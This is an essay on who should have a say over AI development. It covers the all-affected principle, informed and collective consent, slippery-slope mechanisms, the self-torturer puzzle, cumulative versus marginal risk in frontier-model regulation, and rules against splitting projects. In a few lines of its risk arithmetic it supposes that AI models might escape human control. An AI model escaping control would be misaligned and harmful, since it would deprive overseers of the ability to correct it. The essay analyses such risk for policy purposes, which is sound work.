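The Saami Council objected to a balloon flight that would have released nothing, because of what later flights might do. If that reason is good enough, it is hard to see which objectors could be turned away, since nearly every project might lead to something that affects somebody. Some opponents of public scrutiny think consistency then requires examining every project, because any reason for examining a frontier model also applies to a weather app. Others make a political prediction that a government that starts by inspecting frontier models will end up inspecting everything. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

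### What touches all should be decided by all

People who want a say over AI often appeal to the old maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. It goes back to a Roman law rule about guardians who shared responsibility for a child. Medieval lawyers applied it to much larger matters, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to Parliament.

Under the modern version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it as an equal. Theorists mostly use the principle to ask who belongs in an electorate. For example, one country's climate policy affects foreigners who cannot vote there. AI companies also make decisions that affect people in every country, so the principle seems to give the whole world a say in those decisions.

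Taken literally, the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them covers far more than risky technology. A bakery that opens across the road from another affects its rival's income. Nozick imagined a woman choosing a husband from four suitors. Her choice would matter greatly to all five of them, and he asked whether anyone would propose that they put it to a vote.

The principle is also circular. Nobody can tell whom a decision affects without knowing the options, and choosing the options is itself a decision that affects people. For example, a company that never considers delaying a model has already made an important choice before anyone works out who is affected.

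Under a narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, only people whom an authority can force to obey get a say. If a government makes every taxpayer file returns through an AI system, taxpayers have a claim over how it works. The rival baker and the suitors have no such claim, but neither does anyone whom a catastrophic model might kill, since the company training it gives them no orders. The principle is wrong to exclude people from decisions about a project that might kill them while giving them a say over a tax form. Its defenders can answer that citizens already have a say over the state, which can give orders to the company, but this doesn't settle which companies the state should examine.

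### A veto for everyone

Medicine's rule of informed consent gives people more protection than a vote does. A surgeon must explain an operation and its risks, and get the patient's consent before operating. If the same rule applied to risky technology, a developer would need the informed consent of each person the project might harm.

Häggström describes a dilemma, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, about requiring informed consent from everyone a project affects. If each person may refuse, one refusal stops the project, so the rule amounts to a ban on anything that affects many people. If the rule is any weaker, Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for it, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

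Giving each person a veto blocks projects even when almost everyone is in favour. Suppose a project affects a town of 10,000 people, and each of them independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing. On average ten people refuse, and the chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Some residents might also refuse only in the hope that the developer would pay them to agree.

This, like the paralysis problem for rights, makes individual consent unworkable as a general rule. A veto is also not fully neutral, because it protects people from what a developer does but not from losing what others block. If one person's refusal stops research into a cure, a patient with the disease has a great deal at stake but cannot veto the refusal.

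Widespread use of AI products does not show that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing, although some of their defenders say it does. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a shopping list has consented, at most, to the chatbot, and may know nothing about the company's plans to build something far more capable. Others use AI only because they would fall behind at work without it. People who have never opened a chatbot would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

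### Consent by the public as a whole

Häggström's solution is collective consent, in which the public decides through a democratic procedure and the result binds everyone, including those who voted against it. He thinks AI companies need this consent even if they avoid a catastrophe, because success would disrupt the labour market and transform every part of society. It would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

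Collective consent is weaker than a patient's consent to surgery, because a voter who loses must bear the risk anyway. In return, that voter gets an equal say and a chance to win the next vote. This is a reasonable substitute for most public decisions, but a poor one if the project could kill everyone, since there would then be no next vote. A legislature could require a larger majority for such projects, as many constitutions do for amendments, but the larger the majority, the closer the rule comes to giving each voter a veto.

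It is also unclear whose majority should count. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its voters could approve a project that put the other 96% at risk. Some politicians want to give the decision to much smaller groups. City Journal reports that Florida governor Ron DeSantis introduced a bill to let local communities veto data centres, which house the computers that run AI. A town can sensibly decide about noise and water, but it is too small to decide about the AI models, because the company can build in the next town and the models will affect people everywhere.

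In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask a more basic question: whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. They argue that the public may miss its chance to influence the project if it waits. A company sets the agenda for its own consultations, so they are unlikely to address whether it should be allowed to pursue AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* argues that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their money will ultimately determine that agenda.

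### Whether power always needs public approval

The philosopher Shannon Vallor bases the public's claim on power rather than effects. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she told a US Senate committee that power which significantly affects other people's opportunities, welfare and liberties "always requires social and political legitimization". In her view, free people should not have to live under powers that determine their basic liberties if they cannot see, influence or hold those powers to account.

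She says that many uses of AI don't affect basic liberties or opportunities at all, so "always" needn't mean that she would examine everything. She also doesn't think legitimation has to mean a vote. Her list of tools includes legislation, shared moral norms, professional standards and market incentives, and she thinks most significant forms of power need a combination of them.

Some of her examples are much less serious than a catastrophe. She says nobody would let Johnson & Johnson release a powerful heart drug "in beta", with no independent safety tests, yet Tesla and Cruise had tested driverless technology on public roads in much the same way. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023, apparently because the company had concealed evidence about a pedestrian one of its cars had struck and dragged.

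The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he makes five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a need for legitimation.
- It overlaps with forms of governance that already exist.
- Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
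- It is morally short-sighted, so it causes popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

Requiring a citizens' panel for every new chatbot would illustrate the objection about resources. The panels would need a great many people with free evenings, and parents with two jobs could seldom take part. The objection about legitimation works only for some decisions. A company that sells an AI fitness coach to willing adults has little power over anyone, so a vote would have nothing to legitimate. If a company builds a model that can disable a country's electricity grid, Vallor's demand is much harder to dismiss.

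Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency might, for example, have to publish the reasons for its decisions and hear objections. Vallor counts regulation among her tools, so both could support such an agency to regulate the most powerful models.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratising AI against eight common arguments, which they call traps because the arguments seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They also say that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. Some of the dispute over democratising AI is probably about the term's meaning, since a person can oppose citizens' panels on chatbots and still support an elected government's control over dangerous ones.

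Masley worries about what majorities would do with more control. He contrasts pluralist democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share control of government without forcing a way of life on one another, with homogenising democracy, in which the majority imposes the values it considers correct. His imagined vote on a mosque is an example of homogenising democracy. It is also a problem for the all-affected principle, because the Catholic residents, many of whom believe the mosque leads people to hell, could say that it affects them.

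Masley notes that people can attack behaviour they dislike by claiming it burdens others. He thinks this happens with data centres, which, as far as he can tell, cause their neighbours no more trouble than other industries. One reader doubted that ordinary voters share his ideal, since someone who wants to ban fast food wouldn't find the demand ridiculous.

His exceptions for extreme dangers and concentrated power also cover threats to democracy. He fears that AI could make powerful people depend less on everyone else's work, giving them less reason to respect what voters want. He thinks people may respond to such threats by demanding interventions that he wouldn't normally consider for other technologies.

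Masley's position makes sense if only some interests count. People's interest in surviving a neighbour's experiment gives them a claim, but their wish that the neighbour held the right religious beliefs does not. With this restriction, the all-affected principle no longer supports a vote on the mosque, though it still covers the rival baker, who loses money.

### No exit, no undoing and few people in control

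Critics of AI companies often object to people's lack of say over the technology as well as to its effects. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that a few firms are in effect writing the rules for a new system whose inhabitants have "no exit and no voice". *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation) describes patients, workers and job applicants who cannot appeal verdicts from systems they didn't choose, and warns that these arrangements can become too expensive to undo.

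These complaints suggest criteria for deciding which decisions the public has a claim to examine. Outsiders have a stronger claim if they cannot avoid a decision's effects, if nobody can reverse those effects, and if only a few people control the decision.

People can choose not to buy the fitness coach, but they have no such choice about a pandemic. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, unless every employer uses the same software. If a decision is easy to reverse, people can complain about it later. If many companies sell talking dolls, parents can put pressure on one by buying from another.

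Each criterion is too broad by itself. People cannot opt out of seeing a neighbour's ugly fence, an author cannot make readers forget a novel, and a baker may decide alone what to bake. The criteria are more useful together, and only for decisions that could do serious harm.

| Decision | Can outsiders avoid the effects? | Can anyone undo them? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours for a weather app | Yes | Yes, easily | One of many app makers |
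| A chatbot in a doll | Parents can, but a child depends on them | Mostly | One of many toy makers |
| A social network's ranking formula | Only partly, since it can influence elections | The formula, but not an election result | A few large companies |
| Release of a frontier model | No, if others misuse it | Only partly, and hardly at all once copies circulate | A handful of companies |
| Training a model that could kill everyone | No | No | Perhaps one company |

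Under these criteria, the rival baker's case for scrutiny is weak, because there are many bread shops and customers can go back to the old one. There is no case for examining the weather app, so someone who uses the criteria to justify examining a frontier model can consistently leave the app alone.

But the criteria are incomplete because they omit whether someone can understand what they are agreeing to. Outsiders have good reason to test the doll, even though many companies make dolls and a parent can take one away, because a young child cannot judge the risk.

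The same criteria can suggest remedies short of public control. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls for AI systems that people can leave, taking their data with them, and in which every error can be reversed. If a company makes it easy to leave, outsiders have less need to control its decisions. The McGovern Foundation calls for a public hearing before a school district buys an algorithm to grade students, and a right to appeal against automated judgments. These remedies would help students and job applicants a lot, but would not help people who had died because of a model.

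### The slippery slope as a prediction

A good principle for stopping at frontier models does not guarantee that a legislature will stop there. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) studies causal slippery slopes, in which decision A, which you may like, leads other people towards decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even if A and B are easy to tell apart, because it depends on whether other voters, legislators and judges draw the line where you would.

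*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that a first step can make a later one more likely without making it highly likely. A person who likes the first step therefore has to weigh its benefits against the added chance of the later one.

Volokh gives an example in which A lowers the cost of B. A city is considering street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20% want simple cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. Among those who want either kind of camera, 30% think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system therefore gets only 42% of the vote, but one for simple cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and 60% vote to add face recognition and keep the recordings. Voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed, even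 though nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

An inspectorate for frontier models could have a similar effect. Hiring experts and building a laboratory to examine ten models might be expensive, but examining the next hundred might cost much less. Voters who thought inspecting ordinary models was a waste of money might change their votes once the laboratory existed.

A dislike of unequal treatment can also push a law further. In another of Volokh's examples, a state considers paying for children to attend private schools, and he assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote. A plan that includes religious schools gets only 50%, but a plan limited to secular schools passes with 60%. After it passes, the 20% of voters who wanted no payments at all, but think excluding religious schools is worse, support including them. Another 10% switch to opposing the wider plan because they prefer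 the secular one, but it still passes with 60%.

Companies just above a threshold for AI review could exploit this reaction by complaining that rivals just below it avoid review. Their complaint is a poor argument against having a threshold, but it could still win votes.

Weak enforcement can have the same result. Some people who oppose a ban on marijuana would rather enforce it strictly than let everyone ignore it, because they think widespread lawbreaking does more damage than the ban. Similarly, if AI developers evaded a light rule, people who had opposed it might support much more intrusive monitoring.

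A rule may also be so much work to apply that officials prefer a simpler one. An agency that struggled to judge which AI models were dangerous might decide to examine all of them, or it might give up and examine none. Volokh describes a case in which this kind of difficulty pushed towards less regulation. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of eliminating the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so difficult to apply.

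Laws can change attitudes too. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record which telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed recording dialled numbers was proper, although the court had decided only that it was constitutional. Voters who are used to licences for frontier models might come to see licences as normal for all software.

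Volokh doesn't think every mechanism is plausible in every case. He lists six ways registering guns might lead to confiscating them, and finds only two fairly plausible. Both depend on a register making the guns easier to find.

Dean Ball's prediction that industries would load an AI licensing office with rules to protect jobs needs the same kind of examination. The most plausible mechanism is that adding a condition to an existing licence is easier than creating a new system. But industries can already lobby for laws that protect jobs, so the licensing office is responsible only for the additional success it makes possible.

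In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh also describes a case in which an official denied there was a slope. In 1993, when the Princeton Regional Health Commission was considering restrictions on cigarette machines, its vice chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" to a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. This doesn't prove that the first rule caused the second, since the commission might have passed the ban anyway. Many people would also say the result was good.

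### Experiments on slope arguments and widening categories

In *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), Corner, Hahn and Oaksford asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to rate how convincing they found slippery slope arguments, from 0 to 10. The topics ranged from voluntary euthanasia to stopping postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. For each topic, the researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse. People should judge warnings about consequences in roughly this way, so the students were not simply falling for a fallacy.

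A second experiment, with another 60 students, tested whether deciding one case changes how people classify the next. The students read about a dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for their natural beauty. To qualify, an area needed an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 did not. The students had to consider an area with 179 species.

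One group learned that an area with 194 species had also qualified, and 11 of its 15 members said the area with 179 should qualify. Another group learned instead that an area with 218 species had qualified, and none of its 15 members said the area with 179 should. The precedent made a large difference when it was 15 species away but not when it was 39 away.

Two further groups of students rated how convincing they found a slippery slope argument about the same areas. According to the argument, protecting an area with 194 species (218 in the other version) would lead to protecting the one with 179. The average rating was 4 for the version with 194 species and 2.6 for the version with 218. So students found the argument more convincing in the case where other students were more likely to extend the category.

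Three later experiments support this explanation. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found that the more similar the beginning and end of a slope are, the more likely people are to put them in the same category and to find the argument strong. In one experiment, people's confidence in how they had classified the cases predicted how strong they thought the argument was, and this relationship depended on how similar the two ends were.

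These results suggest that reviewing a frontier model could make people more willing to review a slightly less capable one. They give much less reason to expect people to go straight from there to reviewing weather apps, which are very different. Many small extensions might still add up to a large one, but the 2006 experiment tested only one step. Its students also had no written limit to apply. If the rule had been "at least 190 species", the area with 179 would have failed, whatever had happened to its neighbour.

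Categories can also widen even when no one has set a precedent. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some dots blue that they had called purple before. Similar shifts occurred when people looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

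If companies stopped submitting dangerous projects to an AI review board, its members might make the same mistake and begin to treat ordinary projects as dangerous. But the participants in these experiments relied on their own impressions. An official who measured the colour of each dot against a fixed limit would have no reason to judge the dots differently over time. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about a standard such as "unreasonable risk" than about a numerical rule. They provide little evidence about whether legislators would change the rule itself, which also depends on lobbying, elections and money.

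The popularity of slope arguments also does not show whether they are right. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) notes that there has been little empirical research on why people use slippery slope reasoning. It cites evidence that the speaker's characteristics also influence how persuasive people find such an argument. In a study described by PsyPost, researchers used ChatGPT to classify more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit. Comments in conservative communities were more likely to use slippery slope reasoning than those in liberal ones, and comments that used it tended to get more upvotes. The study did not measure how often the predictions came true.

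### Ways to stop a slide

Fear of a slippery slope can block a good policy. Most voters may like policy A, but some reject it because they expect it to lead to policy B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. These voters can reasonably consider who supports A. If a group that campaigns for AI licences also wants to stop AI development altogether, a voter who wants only licences has some reason to be suspicious. Volokh thinks this shortcut can make sense for people with little time to study a proposal, though it may also make political debate nastier.

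Supporters of a limited policy can reassure such voters by making the next step harder. A city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition software. A constitutional right to own guns that still allowed some regulation could make registration more acceptable to gun owners, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. A law on AI review could list the dangers that the agency may consider and leave out job losses. Legislators could still add job losses later, but they would have to amend the law openly.

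Some limits on technology have remained narrow. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and governments have not gone on to ban vaccines or microbiology. Rules can also loosen with experience. Scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, then began to relax them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

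## Small risks that add up

Loosening the recombinant DNA rules step by step did no harm, but a series of small steps that each look sensible can also lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. In Volokh's examples this happens because voters and officials disagree, but it can also happen to one person who never changes their mind.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known case in 1990. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint in a collection of his essays, describes a medical device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next. A man agrees to wear it on these terms:

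- The dial starts at 0.
- At the start of each week he may try out different settings and compare them, after which the dial goes back to where it was.
- He then either stays put or advances by one setting, and he can never retreat.
- Each advance earns him $10,000.

Every week the offer looks excellent, because he gets a lot of money for a change he cannot feel. If he always accepts, after 1,000 weeks (about 19 years) he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

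The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. This violates the standard theory of rational choice, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Yet each of his preferences seems ordinary. Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer in one way or another, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

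One response is that the man misunderstands his own pain. Chappell (2011), in a blog post also called *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argues that the settings cannot all feel exactly the same as their neighbours, or setting 0 would feel the same as setting 1,000. Some steps must therefore increase his pain, even if he cannot tell by comparing neighbouring settings. He might detect the increase indirectly. If setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no worse than setting 2, then setting 2 must be slightly worse than setting 1. On this view, one setting offers the best balance of money and pain, but the man doesn't know which. A commenter replied that Quinn's man cannot detect the differences even indirectly and does not care about pain he could never notice.

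Chappell's point also applies to safety tests. If a company's tests find no difference in danger between a new AI model and the last one, the difference may be too small for those tests to detect. Over ten models, such differences may add up to a large one. The puzzle also arises when each step is noticeable. Most people would accept a slight but noticeable ache for $10,000 and still refuse a lifetime of agony at any price.

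### Where the self-torturer should stop

Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. To find one, he can ignore the tiny steps and compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. If he likes 100 best, he should stop there even though 101 will tempt him, because he made the plan to deal with that temptation.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this is too strict. Suppose the man plans to stop at 25, changes his mind, and stops at 26. He is richer, his pain is still acceptable, and he cannot feel the difference between the two settings. It is hard to see what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who defends a version of the planning answer, thinks a man who abandons his plan should expect to keep going to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply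 that a rational person has good reason to stop before then, with or without a plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer starts from projects with no definite point of completion, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop a writer from finishing the book, and neither will the next, but a writer who always reads one more will never finish. They conclude that such a project requires only that the writer do enough work over the whole period. It also permits the writer to work at a particular moment, even when reading the newspaper would be more pleasant and would do no harm. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

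The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living a life fairly free of pain. He must stop at a setting that satisfies both, but no particular setting is required. If someone offered him only one turn of the dial, he should take it. Tenenbaum and Raffman think standard theory cannot explain why he may refuse that same turn when it is part of a series, since the gain and the pain from it are the same in both cases.

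Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the standard theory. He thinks the puzzle is a sorites in which the vague question is whether the next payment is worth the extra pain. He first imagines a man with precise preferences. Each step brings him 5 units of benefit but increases his total pain by about a third. Early on, the money outweighs the added pain. His net benefit peaks at about 32.5 units at setting 10, and from setting 16 onwards he is worse off than if he had never begun. The claim that the next step is always worth taking is false, and in this version it first fails at the step from setting 10 to setting 11.

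Real preferences are less exact, so the peak spreads out into a zone of borderline cases. Elson says that the man should stop in that zone and can pick any point within it. Stopping earlier clearly gives up a worthwhile gain, and stopping later clearly goes too far. Someone arguing about heaps can decline to answer when a case is borderline, but the man cannot, since staying put is also a choice. Elson admits that he has not solved the version in which the steps are truly imperceptible.

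### What the answers imply for an arbitrary line

Suppose a regulator allows AI models up to 100 on some scale of risk, and a company asks permission for a model at 101. On Quinn's view, the regulator should refuse, even though 101 would have been an equally reasonable limit at the start. On Elson's view, the regulator may choose either limit, provided both are in the borderline zone. In his precise example, the net benefit is about 32 units at settings 9 and 11, barely less than at the peak, so a small error loses almost none of the benefit.

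Tenenbaum and Raffman's view would also let the regulator approve or refuse the model. If they are right, the regulator can refuse without showing that this one model makes the difference between safety and danger, even if the company argues that a refusal is groundless without such proof. It is enough that approving every model would lead to an unacceptable total risk, and that the regulator has to refuse at some point.

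Bratman's prediction of a slide is also more believable for a regulator than for an individual. The self-torturer controls every turn of the dial, whereas a regulator faces new companies, each of which can cite the last exemption. Regulators therefore have a good reason to follow Quinn's advice, even if individuals need not.

Elson favours keeping to somewhat arbitrary targets. In a 2026 article republished by the University of Reading, he says he would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable places to stop. He considers the target of limiting global warming to 2°C similarly arbitrary. Scientific evidence supports a limit of roughly 2°C but doesn't rule out one slightly higher or lower. He thinks governments should stick to the target anyway, because almost any single flight, or even a single country's tax on flights, makes a negligible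 difference to the climate.

### When every step carries the same risk

The self-torturer's steps get worse as the pain mounts, so Elson can find a peak. Some risks have no such peak. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker who thinks the pleasure of one cigarette is worth the risk then faces the same choice each time. They say that under standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences may smoke always or never, but may not smoke a few and quit. They find this implausible, because quitting after a few seems a sensible way to avoid a large total risk.

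A government that sets a risk limit for each new AI model has the same problem as the smoker, because small risks add up. Aaronson meant his 2% limit for AI development as a whole. Häggström calculates that if every company applied it to each release instead, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases.

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^*n*. This is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35.

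| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 35 | 51% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases below 2%, a government would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. For 100 releases, the limit would be about 1 in 5,000. So nobody can work out an acceptable risk for one model without estimating how many will follow, including those from other companies.

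The total risk depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods of building AI are unsafe. If they are, each release has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, no release is dangerous. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk over 35 releases is 38% instead of 51%. If all 35 go well, the chance that the methods are unsafe falls to about 19%, and the risk of the next release falls to about 0.8%. A good record can therefore justify looser rules, much as it did for recombinant DNA.

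That reasoning works only if later models resemble earlier ones. AI companies release new models largely because the new ones can do more. Thirty-five safe releases of models that could not have caused a catastrophe are very little evidence that the first model able to cause one will be safe.

### The case for judging models by marginal risk

AI companies often ask how much risk a new model adds, rather than how much risk there is in total. This added risk, called marginal risk, is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including what people can do without AI, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

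They consider the general approach sensible. Catastrophes are rare and researchers have little evidence about them, so comparing the danger of two models is easier than estimating the absolute danger of either. Measuring marginal risk also shows where precautions would be wasted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this approach to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and modify them. If such a model only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, it adds very little risk. The framework would therefore require the most intensive tests and outside audits for models that surpass the best closed ones, and much less for models well below that level.

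This is a strong argument against treating every release alike. A small company that publishes a model weaker than ten others already on the internet does almost nothing to help a terrorist, and a year-long review of it would occupy experts who could be examining something new.

### How marginal risk can approve an unacceptable total

Small risks can add up to an intolerable one when a regulator judges each against a baseline that includes the risks it has already approved. In an invented example, the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% before any AI model exists, and the public would tolerate at most 5%. A regulator approves any model that adds no more than half a percentage point to the current risk, which includes the risk from earlier models. Each new model adds exactly that much. The eighth brings the total to 5%, but the regulator also approves the ninth and tenth because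 they pass the same test. If it had kept the original 1% as its baseline and allowed a total increase of four points, it would have refused the ninth.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern. A "pre-AI" baseline assumes only the technology of, for example, 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers state their baseline and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it gets too high.

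A moving baseline is harmless if the rule allows no increase in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under that rule, each new railway can only hold the risk steady or reduce it. The paper also cites a limit in American aviation that doesn't depend on how safe other aircraft are. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

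Some AI companies have reserved the right to do something similar. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six had safety policies in October 2025 that referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards in the same situation, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's policy for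 making its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

OpenAI's last condition would prevent it from having the weakest safeguards, but not from weakening them repeatedly. If a careless competitor cut its safeguards every year, OpenAI could cut its own each time and still keep them slightly stronger than the competitor's, as long as it judged each change too small to matter. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company's decision leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

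The companies' reasoning assumes that a second unsafe model adds little risk to the first, but how much it adds depends on the danger. A terrorist who already has access to one model that will help design a weapon may gain little from another, unless they don't know about the first or can get further by using both. The harm from bad medical advice, however, grows with the number of people who receive it. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

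Marginal risk can also make a terrible choice look minor because others are making it too. In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The post's author disagrees and begins a counterexample with three developers and an independent 80% probability for each. If that is each one's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and it is still 96% if one developer stops. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, while taking an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe.

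Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have died anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

The figure of 3.2 points correctly measures how much one developer would reduce the danger by withdrawing if nobody else did. But a government that can stop all three developers is choosing between a 99.2% risk and no risk from them. A regulator can therefore reasonably use marginal risk to decide which models to examine first, but it also needs a limit on the total risk.

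### Rules against splitting a project

Environmental regulators faced a similar problem decades ago. If the law requires a study only for projects above a certain size, a developer can avoid it by dividing a large project into smaller ones. Ireland, for example, required an environmental assessment of new peat extraction only above 50 hectares, so developers could strip a large bog in stages without one. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland*. It held that a country may set size limits, but must stop developers from splitting projects to avoid assessment and must consider the combined effect of small projects.

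American law developed a comparable rule under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study major actions that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts". Courts enforced the idea too. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), a federal appeals court faulted the energy regulator for reviewing one of four connected upgrades to a gas pipeline without considering the other three.

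The federal rule is now much weaker. The Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025, effective April, and made the repeal final in January 2026. The Act and the older court decisions remain in force, but agencies now follow their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer to agencies on where a review should end. The Court held that the agency approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that might result. Some states have stricter laws. California still treats a project as "the whole of an action", so a developer there cannot define the project as its first small piece.

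American courts often distinguish a genuine small project from part of a larger one by asking whether it would be worth building if the rest were never built. A short road between two towns passes this test, but half a bridge fails because it is useless on its own. An AI company that divided one dangerous training run into five stages would also fail, because nobody would want a model after only the first stage. But a company that releases a slightly better model every two months would pass, since customers will pay for each one. A rule against splitting projects can therefore stop a company from disguising a large step as several small ones, but only a rule on combined effects can limit steps that really are small and separate.

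### A danger point that nobody can locate

People can agree on a limit on the total most easily when everyone knows where disaster begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people know that a danger point exists but not where it is. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of a game.

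Each student had 20 chips to keep or contribute. The first ten cost 10 cents each to contribute and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but the pledges weren't binding.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15 each. In the second, the students knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the third, they knew the loss, but the threshold would be chosen at random between 100 and 200 chips after they had contributed. The fourth combined both kinds of uncertainty.

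Most groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Students tended to pledge less than they had proposed and then to contribute less than they had pledged.

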